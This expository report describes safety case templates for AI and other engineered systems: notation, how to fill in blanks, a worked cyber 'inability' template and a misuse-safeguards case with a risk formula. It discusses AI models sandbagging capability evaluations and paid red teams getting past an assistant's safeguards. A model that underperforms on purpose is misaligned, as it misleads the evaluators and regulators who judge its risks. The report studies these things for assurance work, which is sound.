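# Safety case templates and whether non-specialists can write safety cases with them

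## What a safety case template is and who is asked to fill it in

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, usually for a regulator. By 2024, AI developers, governments and academics had begun to consider them for the most capable AI systems (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). A template is a reusable outline of such an argument, with blanks for the details of a particular system. It saves the writer from working out the whole argument from scratch, and some people hope it will also let staff with no training in safety arguments write a sound one.

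Tim Kelly, an engineer at the University of York, explained the definition almost word by word in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003). He wrote that safety cases argue for "acceptable" safety because nobody can achieve absolute safety, and that they name a context because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong one. As an example, he asks the reader to imagine arguing that an ordinary house-brick is safe. Kelly found that the safety cases he reviewed often neglected the argument. Engineers supplied hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine into an accident) without explaining why these showed the system to be safe. A document titled "Safety Case" may therefore lack the argument that a safety case requires.

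British regulators came to this form partly through accidents. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces it to two principles in the Robens Report of 1972: those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and within a decade reportable accidents there had fallen by more than 75%. Much else changed offshore in those years, so safety cases may not explain the fall. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

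For AI, Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. All three assume the system is unsafe until they find the argument for its safety convincing.

### A safety case in miniature

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the sample claim that an AI system is acceptably safe for summarising documents inside approved company environments. The small safety case below starts from that claim, and the rest of it is invented.

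| Part | What the author writes |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The assistant is acceptably safe for summarising internal documents for the company's staff. |
| Sub-claim 1 | The assistant cannot send a document outside the company. |
| Sub-claim 2 | Its summaries mislead readers on important points less often than the limit the company has set. |
| Side-claim | Leaks and misleading summaries are the only ways the assistant could do serious harm in this use. |
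| Evidence for sub-claim 2 | A report in which reviewers compared 500 summaries with the original documents. |
| Defeater | All 500 documents were shorter than ten pages, and staff will mostly use the assistant on long contracts. |

The side-claim is easy to overlook because it describes the list of sub-claims and adds no information about the assistant, but the top claim depends on it. If the assistant can also show an employee personnel files that the employee has no right to see, both sub-claims may be true and the top claim false.

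A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which give grounds for believing the opposite of the claim, from undercutting defeaters, which give grounds for doubting it. The problem with the short documents is an undercutting defeater. Nobody has shown that the assistant handles long contracts badly, but the report no longer gives much reason to think that it handles them well. A set of contracts with badly misleading summaries would be a rebutting defeater. The author can answer the doubt by running a new test on long documents or by narrowing the top claim to short ones. Sub-claim 1 still has no evidence, so the case is unfinished.

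### Two notations

The British consultancy Adelard developed the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is an established fact such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects them. Users build a case from five kinds of step, called blocks, which researchers identified by studying real safety cases. A user can split a claim into parts (decomposition), replace it with a claim about something equivalent (substitution), make it more precise (concretion), compute or prove it (calculation), or support it directly with evidence (evidence incorporation). The miniature uses decomposition at the top and evidence incorporation at the bottom. Each block has a place for a side-claim that justifies the step. Bloomfield and colleagues say they often leave side-claims out of their own templates for brevity, but that a real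 case would have to state and justify them.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was developed at York in the 1990s. It calls claims "goals", pieces of evidence "solutions", and the approach that links them a "strategy"; other symbols record context, assumptions and justifications. In GSN, the miniature's top claim would be a goal, "argue over each way the assistant could do harm" would be the strategy, and the report on 500 summaries would be a solution. Rushby finds that CAE emphasizes the reasons for each step more than GSN does, while GSN places more emphasis on the argument's overall structure. GSN lets an author connect a goal to its sub-goals without a strategy or justification, and he warns that different readers may then supply different reasons. An author who starts from a skeleton in either notation may therefore have to notice that the inferences are missing and supply them.

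### Checklist, pattern, template, finished case

A checklist sets out what people must do or produce. The guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, known as DO-178C, set 71 objectives for the most critical software but don't explicitly say why meeting them makes the software trustworthy. Rushby observes that the committee that wrote them presumably had an argument in mind. The approach has worked well for airliners. When Rushby wrote, investigators had traced some serious incidents to faulty requirements for software, but none to faulty software itself. A new kind of system has no such record, which is one reason to ask for an explicit argument.

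A pattern is a smaller reusable piece of argument. *Safety Case Patterns* (Kelly and McDermid, April 1998) includes one for arguing that a system is safe because each of its functions is safe. The pattern has blanks for the system and for each function, and a context box where the writer must list the safety-related functions. The writer must also claim either that the functions do not interact or that their interactions are not hazardous. Without one of these claims the argument fails, because two functions that are safe alone can be dangerous together.

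A template covers a whole safety case or a large part of one. Like this report, Lee and colleagues treat patterns as modular pieces and templates as blueprints that arrange many claims, arguments and items of evidence. Older writers often use "pattern" for both. Authors also disagree about how much of the thinking a template should contain. Bloomfield and colleagues describe two extremes. One is like a legal form for a will, where somebody has already done the thinking and the user fills in names. The other is like a Microsoft Word template, which handles the routine parts and leaves the hard ones to the user. For autonomous systems, they wanted templates to serve as scaffolding, with enough discussion around each diagram for users to develop their own understanding. Someone who only fills in the blanks in such a template gets much less help from it than the diagram suggests.

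Instantiation means turning a template into a finished safety case for one system in one setting. The author fills in every blank, makes every choice, attaches the evidence and answers the defeaters.

### Where reusable arguments came from

Engineers reused safety arguments long before they had a method for it, by copying text from the last project's safety case into the next one. Kelly and McDermid listed the problems with this. The new system's context might differ from the old one's, so that an assumption no longer held. Nobody could trace where an argument had come from, so a faulty one could spread from project to project. And experienced authors never wrote down what they knew about good arguments.

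Kelly and McDermid's remedy was to record safety arguments that worked well as "patterns". The idea came from the architect Christopher Alexander, who had tried to record what makes a courtyard or a street pleasant to use, and software designers had already adopted it to record good designs. Kelly and McDermid extended GSN with symbols for a blank that the author has yet to fill, a goal that still needs support, a branch that repeats once for every function or hazard, and a choice between alternatives.

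They wanted elements and themes that authors could adapt, rather than whole reusable safety cases. They also insisted that a pattern include written guidance with its diagram, including where not to use it, to prevent "ignorant and inappropriate use". Their worked example is an argument that a developer has reduced each risk as low as reasonably practicable, a test in British safety law that weighs the cost of a further precaution against its benefit. In the accompanying text, they warn of several pitfalls, such as defining "intolerable", "tolerable" and "negligible" risk in a way that leaves some level of risk uncovered.

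Later templates were larger. *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, by Hawkins and Kelly, collected patterns that an author could combine into one argument about a system's software. Adelard published templates for weapons and explosives that the British military buys, and a code of practice for using them. Rushby valued such templates highly but saw a problem with their size. An author can state exactly when a single step is valid, but it is much harder to do this for a whole template.

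Bloomfield and colleagues extended the method to machine learning with templates they wrote at Adelard for Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. They had in mind a driverless vehicle carrying equipment over fairly easy ground and a surveillance drone. The five templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor for a learned component, a sensor that relies on machine learning, and changes to the system after deployment. They include diagrams and lists of defeaters, some of which came from two workshops with defence staff and outside experts. The intended users were the engineers and developers of autonomous systems, and the regulators or officials who must decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Early readers responded well to the templates, but Bloomfield and colleagues had yet to fill them in for a specific vehicle and named that as their next step. Later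 writers built on this work for general-purpose AI, first with a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability, then with the library of templates by Lee and colleagues.

### What an assurance specialist is trained to do

AI evaluators know how to design a test, run it and report the score, and engineers know how the system works and how it tends to fail. Neither job normally requires writing an argument that the system is safe enough, which involves several other skills.

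The writer must first frame a claim that is worth supporting. It needs to be about an outcome, specify the use and setting it covers, and be precise enough that it could be false. "The model was tested with the best available methods" doesn't qualify, because it describes a process. The writer must then give a reason for each inference. Rushby gives the example of an aircraft part that engineers show to be safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two. The conclusion that the part is safe follows only if there are no other modes of operation, so somebody has to think to ask whether there are any.

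People don't naturally look for defeaters, because they tend to notice what supports what they already believe. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by British practitioners and academics, devotes a whole paper to this bias and tells authors to plan work that could turn up evidence against their claims. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest trying to refute the claim by building a counter-case. They also held workshops to collect doubts from other people, which suggests that even experienced authors do not find every doubt on their own.

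Judging whether the evidence is enough may be the hardest skill to put into a template. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group asks authors to justify any difference between the conditions in which they gathered the evidence and those the claim covers. This check catches the short documents in the miniature. But a safety argument seldom amounts to proof, and according to Rushby there is no generally accepted way to measure its strength, so authors and reviewers have to use judgement.

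Assurance specialists also lack some of the necessary expertise. Setting a pass mark for a component that uses machine learning requires translating statistical measures of confidence into a level of tolerable risk, which Bloomfield and colleagues think takes expertise in both risk management and machine learning. A safety specialist working alone could write a well-organized argument that relies on a test whose weaknesses only an evaluator would see.

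### Why the question arises for AI

In traditional engineering, experts usually write a new safety case for each project and revise it through repeated reviews. Lee and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't work for AI. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and a company that builds a product on another firm's model may find that the supplier has changed the model without notice. Each change can invalidate previously sound evidence, so someone has to keep revisiting the case, and the developer's own staff are the people available to do it. Lee and colleagues write that assurance must often fall to "teams without formal safety-case experience". They cite no survey for this, but it fits what Buhl and colleagues found two years earlier, that developers and regulators still had to build the capacity to review safety cases. Buhl and colleagues also urged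 developers to build the capacity to write them.

There are three main views about what templates can do for non-specialist teams. The first is that a good template supplies enough of the reasoning for a developer's own staff to write a sound safety case. The second is that the reasoning is the skilled part of the work, so a trained author has to write the case or direct those who do. The third is that non-specialists can use templates, provided that someone checks each time whether the conditions the template's argument depends on hold for the system in question.

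## How a template is adapted and filled in, step by step

How much a template helps a non-specialist depends on how much work remains after they choose it. They have to enter names and numbers, and also decide which parts of the argument to keep, which to repeat and which to write from scratch.

### The kinds of blank

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) has a symbol for each kind of blank.

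| Blank | Symbol | What the author does |
|---|---|---|
| Named parameter | A small triangle under the box, with the blank's name in curly brackets | Replaces the name with a real system, hazard or number |
| Repeated branch | A solid ball on the arrow, sometimes with a number beside it | Writes the branch once for each hazard, function or type of user |
| Optional branch | A hollow ball on the arrow | Keeps the branch or deletes it |
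| Choice | A solid diamond where the arrows divide, with a label such as "1 of 3" | Picks the permitted number of branches |
| Undeveloped claim | A hollow diamond under the box | Builds the whole argument beneath the claim |

A diamond with a line across the middle marks a claim that needs both a name and an argument. *Safety Case Patterns: Theory and Applications* (Denney and Pai, 2015) also describes loops, which let an author repeat the same piece of argument, for instance for a system, then its parts, then the parts of those parts.

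A small difference in how someone reads these symbols can lead them to leave out part of an argument. Denney and Pai define the solid ball as "zero or more" copies of a branch. In the 2021 standard, an unlabelled ball means one or more, and a pattern that permits none has to include a range starting at zero. If the branch covers hazards, someone who learned Denney and Pai's older definition could omit it and believe they had followed the pattern.

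The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) includes a worked example about aircraft software. The pattern's top claim is that some software is acceptably safe to operate within some larger system. Beneath it, one branch repeats for each hazard the software might contribute to, and inside that branch another repeats for each way it might contribute. The entries for an engine's fuel-control software fit in a short table. The software could contribute to fuel starvation through its management of fuel distribution, of the pumps or of the cut-off valve. It could contribute to fuel exhaustion through its monitoring of the fuel or its control of fuel jettison. Copying the table into the pattern produces five separate claims, each of which needs evidence. (The group reserves the word "template" for this arrangement of a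 repetitive pattern and a table of entries, which is narrower than the sense used here.)

Software could do the copying, but someone who knows engines has to judge whether engineers have correctly identified all the system's hazards. The pattern assumes they have, and that assumption passes into the finished argument unchanged, whatever the table contains. *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) stores every GSN symbol as data so that engineers can search a safety case for claims that still lack evidence. Such a search easily finds a blank that hasn't been filled in, but it can't find a hazard that nobody identified, because no blank exists for it.

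### The order of work

According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, the written guidance that accompanies a pattern should explain how to apply it, including the order in which to develop its parts where that matters, and what work remains afterwards. For a template that covers most of a safety case, a sensible order is:

1. Choose a template by the kind of argument it contains. Arguing that a system can't cause a harm takes different evidence from arguing that safeguards prevent it.
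2. Check that the template applies. The author compares its stated conditions with the real system before entering anything, and works the conditions out from the diagram if nobody has written them down.
3. Fix the scope, meaning the version of the system, who can use it, and how they get access. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but can't recall one that people have already downloaded, so the second kind of release needs more foresight.
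4. Fill in the parameters from the top down, because a change to the user or the setting alters what the lower claims have to show.
5. Add and delete branches. After each deletion, the author rereads any side-claim that the list of branches is complete, since it now describes a shorter list.
6. Attach evidence to the lowest claims, and confirm that it matches the scope fixed in step 3.
7. Answer the defeaters, both those printed in the template and any that the author or colleagues can add. GSN shows a challenge as a dashed arrow and puts a cross through a claim that the challenge has defeated.

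The author often has to go back from the last step to an earlier one, because narrowing the scope to answer a defeater means rereading every claim below. The finished argument must not contain any placeholder symbols unless a table supplies the entries.

### The cyber inability template, level by level

In an inability argument, a developer argues that a system is safe because it can't do something dangerous. If a model couldn't help anyone attack a computer network even with every safeguard switched off, its developer doesn't need to show that the safeguards work. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) wrote a template for this argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They chose cyberattacks because researchers already had a fairly developed understanding of how AI might contribute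 to them. The institute's staff observe in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that people make an inability argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The template sets out the steps explicitly in CAE, with claims numbered by level.

Level 0 is the claim that the whole system poses no unacceptable risk. Level 1 divides this by domain into cyber risk, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, loss of control over the AI, and any others the safety case's author thinks necessary. Goemans and colleagues develop only the cyber branch. They don't set a numerical threshold for "unacceptable" risk because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably and that using one would suggest more rigour than exists. They also assume that someone outside the safety case has already weighed the system's benefits against its risks. The safety case's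 author therefore has to get the definition of "unacceptable" from elsewhere.

At Level 2, the safety case's author separates conventional attacks, which use techniques that people understand and already observe, from novel attacks, which would use AI in ways nobody yet knows. A developer can list and test for conventional attacks but not novel ones, so the template requires evidence that the developer will watch for new attacks, revise the safety case when it finds them, and take the system offline quickly in an emergency. This half of the cyber argument therefore relies on a promise to respond rather than on inability. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters and leave the author to answer them: harm could occur faster than the developer notices it, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

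Level 3 contains the risk models, each of which combines a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. Actors fall into seven tiers, from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced nation state. In the example that Goemans and colleagues carry through the lower levels, a "technical non-expert" uses the AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities (security flaws) in critical national infrastructure, such as water or energy supply. Developers have to test at least the "easiest" risk models, on the reasoning that a system too weak to help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. The AI provides "uplift" only if it brings the actor up to the level of a higher tier, so an AI that let a non-expert attack ten times as many targets with no more skill wouldn't count. Goemans and colleagues recognise this and call for a framework that also covers the scale and frequency of attacks.

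At Level 4, the author chooses proxy tasks, because nobody can test a model by letting it attack a real power station. The template has two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the solver uses security skills to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, so the result is easy to score. Each suite needs a pass mark, and for an inability argument the model has to score below it.

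At Level 5, the author justifies the tasks and the pass mark. The tasks have to predict real-world ability, and the pass mark has to separate scores that indicate the model would help an attacker from scores that don't. This requires baselines, which are the scores people in each tier achieve without AI. Baselines ideally come from experiments, though volunteers don't have the motives or constraints of real attackers. The template's defeaters at this level are that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model does badly on, and that scoring skills separately might miss what they can do in combination.

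At Level 6, the author decides how to run the test. An AI agent can attempt the tasks alone, an evaluator can give it hints, or human volunteers can attempt them with the AI's help. Testing with volunteers measures uplift most directly, but it is expensive and difficult to do well. An automated test covers a different danger, that someone might use the model to build an agent more capable than its user. At Level 7, the author records the result and any independent review of the scoring.

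The remaining claims form an eighth level (numbered C8, though printed under a second "Level 7" heading) and concern whether the test drew out everything the model can do. A model may score too low because the evaluators didn't try hard enough or because it underperforms on purpose, which Goemans and colleagues call prosaic underelicitation and sandbagging respectively. To rule out weak effort, evaluators should keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further work brings little gain, then let outsiders read the transcripts. The main evidence against sandbagging also comes from extra training, because a model that was hiding its ability would be expected to improve suddenly when trained on correct solutions. One of the template's defeaters is that a nation state may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of vulnerabilities. In 2024, Goemans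 and colleagues thought models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but an author who uses the template for a later model has to make that judgement again.

### Side-claims with no evidence

Every level after the first has a side-claim, and the support for these varies a great deal.

| Side-claim | What it asserts | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| C1.X | The list of risk domains is complete, and risks that are acceptable singly remain acceptable together | Outside assessments or a standard hazard analysis |
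| C2.x | Conventional and novel attacks cover every relevant cyberattack | None |
| C3.x | The author has chosen the right risk models | Respected published work or outside review |
| C4.x | The proxy tasks and pass marks are adequate | The argument at Level 5 |
| C5.x | Nothing about the proxy tasks matters except their selection and the pass marks | None |
| C6.x | The ways of running the test suit the risk model | Expert input |
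| C7.x | The test drew out the model's full capability | The argument at Level 8 |
| C8.x | Weak effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a score that is too low | None |

Goemans and colleagues openly leave C2.x, C5.x and C8.x as assumptions. Each is a claim that a list is complete, and Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. Leaving these claims as assumptions is reasonable in a proof-of-concept template, but an author who copies them into a real safety case takes responsibility for them, and each has a weakness.

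The argument for C2.x is that conventional and novel attacks are opposites, which would make C2.x true by logic. But the glossary defines a conventional attack as one whose techniques are "well-understood and currently observed", and a novel attack as one that uses currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have demonstrated in a laboratory but no attacker has used fits neither definition. Defining a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional could fix this, but the developer's monitoring would then have to cover more.

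The weakness in C8.x also comes from the glossary, which defines prosaic underelicitation as effort that falls short of what the threat actor could "reasonably foreseeably" manage. If someone invents an unforeseeable and much better way of using the model a year after the test, the old score will be too low even though the evaluators worked hard and the model hid nothing. One item missing from C5.x is the number of tasks, which matters in the example below.

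### One branch, filled in with invented numbers

Every number, test and company in this example is invented. A developer wants to argue that its new model can't uplift a technical non-expert in finding vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. In the template's glossary, this is someone like a data analyst, with little or no knowledge of security, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier up is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience. To complete the branch, the author and the evaluation team make these decisions:

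| Decision | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Release the case covers | One version of the model, available to paying customers on the developer's servers |
| Threat actor | Technical non-expert |
| Way of doing harm | Finding vulnerabilities; exploiting them gets its own suite |
| Target | Control systems at water companies |
| What counts as uplift | The non-expert performs as well as an apprentice |
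| Proxy tasks | 40 challenges, each with a flaw hidden in unfamiliar code |
| Who represents each tier | 12 data analysts and 12 junior security staff |
| Conditions for these people | Eight hours each, with internet search but no AI |
| How to calculate a baseline | The group's average: 6 tasks (15%) for non-experts and 18 (45%) for apprentices |
| Pass mark | The model must solve fewer than 14 tasks (35%) |
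| How to run the test | An AI agent works alone, and an evaluator can give hints |
| How much help to give | Up to three hints per task |
| How many attempts to allow | Five, and one success is enough |
| When to stop improving the agent | After two rounds with no gain |
| Evidence against sandbagging | Training on correct solutions produced no sudden jump |
| Who reviews the result | An outside security firm, which reads all the transcripts |
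| How to answer the defeater about private training data | Set it aside, because a non-expert wouldn't have such data |

The model solves 12 of the 40 tasks, or 30%. This is below the pass mark, so the author attaches the report and the branch appears complete.

A different baseline could have reversed the result. The average doesn't show how much the apprentices vary. If the weakest apprentice solved only 11 tasks, the model has already outperformed someone in the higher tier. An author who used that apprentice's score as the pass mark would have to conclude that the model failed.

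The test method is also open to doubt, because the risk model is about a non-expert working with the AI, whereas the test mostly measures the AI. The average non-expert solved six tasks alone and the model solved 12. If they solved no tasks in common, the two together could solve 18, which is the apprentices' average. The author can't tell from the two scores whether this would happen, and would have to compare the lists of solved tasks or run an experiment with people.

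C5.x can also fail because 40 tasks are too few to show whether the model's true success rate is above or below the pass mark, even though the tasks may be realistic and the pass mark sensible. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of tasks of this kind, a score of 30% gives a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 45%, so the true rate could be well above the pass mark. With the same score, the suite would need about 350 tasks to bring the top of the interval down to 35%.

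Someone trained in statistics would probably notice the small sample, and a security expert might object to the average. The template has a place for each objection, but the author has to think of them.

### When an inability argument no longer applies

The invented model scored five points below the threshold. The AI Security Institute warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because doubts about whether the tasks are realistic, whether the threshold is right and whether the model is sandbagging matter more. Once a model has the dangerous capability, developers can no longer use the argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction, with an inability case for models that lack the capability and a case based on measures against misuse for models that have it.

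*Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability. Nobody can honestly fill in the inability template for a model whose developer has reached that conclusion. An author could still fill in every blank, for example by picking harder tasks or raising the pass mark, and the finished diagram would look much like an honest one. The right response is to stop at the step of checking whether the template applies, and to choose an argument from safeguards instead.

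*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer's AI assistant. Clymer worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and several co-authors worked at the AI Security Institute. The developer has already found that the assistant, without safeguards, could help people do large-scale harm. It argues that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a set limit, which requires changing most of the inability template.

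| | Inability argument | Safeguards argument |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The AI can't raise an actor to a higher tier | The AI adds less expected harm than the limit |
| What evaluators test | The model without safeguards, at its full capability | The model behind safeguards like those in the product |
| What they measure | Tasks solved | Time needed to get harmful requests answered |
| Pass mark | A score on a suite of tasks | An amount of expected harm per year |
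| After release | Monitoring for novel attacks | Continued attempts to break the safeguards, with a deadline for repairs |

### How the safeguards case works

The case has three main claims below the top one. C1 is that the assistant can raise the risk only by helping novices along one route to harm. C2 is that the risk along that route stays below the limit if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies. C3 is that the safeguards will stay in place. Most of the work goes into supporting C2.

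Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represent the whole route. A red team, people the developer pays to get past its safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to these requests. Clymer and colleagues specify that red team members should be better at this than a typical novice, earn large sums when they succeed, and own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer the safeguards to hold. This produces a curve for each person relating hours of effort to requests answered.

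Some safeguards would disrupt this test. If the developer kept banning the red team's accounts, the team would spend its time opening new ones. The developer therefore tells red team members when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team finds out how long a ban actually delays someone.

The developer still has to choose between three ways of handling the correct answers, much like the choice marked by a "1 of 3" diamond in GSN. It can hide the answers from the red team and penalise wrong submissions, which is most realistic. It can hide the answers but allow repeated submissions. Or it can reveal the answers in advance, which makes the red team's job easiest and so gives the most cautious result. Clymer and colleagues use the second option and think any of the three could form part of a valid safety case. Hiding the answers becomes harder over time, because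 people who have worked on a request before may already know the answer.

The next step converts hours into harm. The annual risk in a given situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts novices make in a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt, *f(t)* describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds. (In the printed equation for the world without the assistant, Clymer and colleagues use the success rate for the assistant without safeguards. Their own definitions show that it should be the rate with no assistant.)

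The red team's results enter through *p(t)*:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests, *Q* is how many a novice can make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for that many requests. In an invented example, 100 requests at five a day take 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, a novice has the same chance of success on day 80 as they would have had on day 20 without safeguards. If most novices would give up before day 80, the risk falls sharply.

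The model makes six assumptions, including that each attempt is independent and that the assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues say some of these assumptions are false, but a developer can choose cautious values. They also call the model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

The red team keeps working after the release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses and share what they find. The developer commits to improving the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the forecast risk approaches the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. They say the one-month deadline is arbitrary and would be too late if a user could do large-scale harm within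 days.

### What an author would have to change for a cyber case

The safeguards case isn't ready to fill in for a model like GPT-6 Astra. Clymer and colleagues present it as suitable for any type of misuse, but parts of it still refer to making pathogens. For example, they dismiss the possibility that someone has secretly corrupted the model's training data because nobody able to do so would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens. If an author replaced "develop pathogens" with "carry out cyberattacks", the sentence would read well but could be false, since a criminal group or a hostile government might want to help novices carry out cyberattacks. The author therefore needs a new argument or a new test.

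The case is written for harms that take a novice weeks of repeated use. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem, and they warn that a representative set of requests is hard to write when there are many routes to harm. Both problems could arise with cyberattacks, depending on the risk model. Someone adapting the case to cyberattacks might have to shorten the one-month deadline and repeat the simulation, or conclude that no repair would be fast enough and limit who can use the model from the start.

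A safety case author who changes templates still has to show what the model can't do. C1 rules out every way of raising the risk above the limit except helping novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They support this claim with an expert assessment of capability tests. Elsewhere they rely on the assistant being unable to cause large-scale harm by itself. For a model at a developer's highest cyber level, the safety case author would have to establish both points again, or add branches for skilled attackers and for the model acting alone. Expert assessment is also the only support for the claims that the harmful requests are representative and that the numbers in the risk calculation are cautious. A developer's staff can copy the structure of these claims, but they need people who understand the threat to judge whether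 the claims are true.

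## The view that templates let a system's developers write the case

Assurance specialists can build much of the expert judgement a safety case needs into a template, so it doesn't have to come from the person who writes the case. The specialists would work out which claims the argument needs, why the lower claims support the higher ones, and what evidence would be enough. The system's developers would then supply the facts, which they usually know better than an outside specialist does.

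Dividing the work this way makes sense partly because specialists are scarce. Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues, in *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the argument as one of the harder parts of an assurance case to create and say that few people have the expertise. By writing a template, a specialist can help every developer of a given kind of product instead of one project at a time. A shared template also helps a regulator's staff, who can compare two products claim by claim and concentrate on the differences. If every developer structures its case differently, they can't easily apply what they learned from one case to the next.

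Another reason to use a template is that experts set the standard of evidence before the product exists, when they don't yet know which results the standard will have to accommodate. People who write a safety case for a finished product have an incentive to decide that the evidence they already have is good enough. Wassyng and colleagues expect setting the standard early to reduce confirmation bias. They also expect it to save money, since a company that writes its case late has to repeat much of the planning it did at the start.

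### A template that serves as the standard

Wassyng and his co-authors, most of whom work at the McMaster Centre for Software Certification in Canada, object that standards for safety-critical software mainly tell developers how to work. They argue that a good process makes a good product more likely but doesn't guarantee one. They propose that a community of experts agree on a complete assurance case for one type of product, with gaps for the evidence, and that this template serve as the standard. Developers would use it to plan the product and would collect the evidence during development. Certifiers would judge the result against the same template.

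To see what such a template would contain, Wassyng and colleagues imagine finished cases for two similar products, such as an insulin pump and a pump that delivers painkillers. Both are infusion pumps, which deliver fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Whatever the two cases share becomes the fixed part of the template, and claims that differ only in a name or number get a parameter. Any part that only one product needs becomes an option. Three features of insulin pumps illustrate the kinds of option:

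| Feature | What the developer chooses | Why the argument changes |
|---|---|---|
| A light for reading the screen in the dark | Include the branch or leave it out | The light affects battery use and access to the pump's data |
| The connector for the tubing, which may be a standard type called a Luer | Exactly one branch | Each connector has different advantages and risks for delivering insulin |
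| Blood glucose readings from a linked meter, typed in by hand, or both | At least one branch | Typing them in probably carries less risk of a security problem |

The evidence always differs between products, so the template describes the evidence each lowest-level claim needs and the conditions, called acceptance criteria, that the evidence must meet before it can support the claim. For the claim that a pump behaves as its requirements specify, the evidence might be a test report. The criteria could then set how much of the pump's behaviour the tests must cover and how many known faults may remain. Wassyng and colleagues knew of no industrial safety case whose authors had tried to define such criteria.

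Acceptance criteria are the best reason to think a template could replace some of a trained author's judgement. In the invented cyber test described earlier, the result depended on whether the author used the average apprentice or the weakest one as the baseline. A template with acceptance criteria would settle that choice before anyone tested the model. The developer's staff would still have to run the test properly, but they wouldn't have to decide what score was low enough.

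The reasoning also has to be written out, and non-specialists need this more than experts do. Wassyng (2015), in *A Template for an Assurance Case*, complains that most assurance cases have no explicit argument, only a label such as "Argue over mitigation of hazards". He compares this to proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers by writing "Argue over the product of known primes + 1". A mathematician will recognise the idea behind Euclid's proof, but a reader who doesn't know the proof learns almost nothing. The McMaster group therefore wants writers to explain at every step how they divided the claim, why they divided it that way, and why the claim follows from the parts.

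### What the McMaster group leaves unsolved

Wassyng and colleagues try to make the top of the template stable by putting everything product-specific lower down. Their top claim, that a device does its job with tolerable risk, rests on four others: that its requirements are correct, that the device meets them and its developers have dealt with any new hazards they introduced, that maintenance won't make it less safe, and that people will use it within the limits its designers assumed. Unlike most authors, they don't organise the case around a list of hazards, because nobody can prove that such a list is complete.

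Even the top level changed as the group developed the idea. In the 2015 version, the fourth claim was that the device stays safe when its hardware malfunctions, and none of the four top-level claims required developers to show that people would use the device within the designers' assumptions.

Wassyng and colleagues also acknowledge that developers might fill in the blanks mindlessly, so they want wording that makes developers think about each claim and explain why their evidence is sufficient. That protects quality, but it also leaves developers with some of the judgement the template was supposed to spare them. The group is sure that every template will have omissions, and says that someone needs to develop a way to recognise these "holes" when a product has an unexpected feature. In the 2015 version, Wassyng calls "unknown unknowns" a genuine challenge, because a system's safety can't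 be settled one part at a time.

Altering a template causes a related difficulty. A developer may do this when the template doesn't quite fit its product, as long as the developer records each change. If the template contains explicit reasoning, the developer can trace which claims the change affects. But Wassyng and colleagues say that changing a claim in a way that also changes the reasoning "appears to be risky", because nobody knows whether engineers can safely reassess only part of an argument. The developer then has to repair the part of the argument that the experts' work no longer covers.

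### Turning an existing standard into a template

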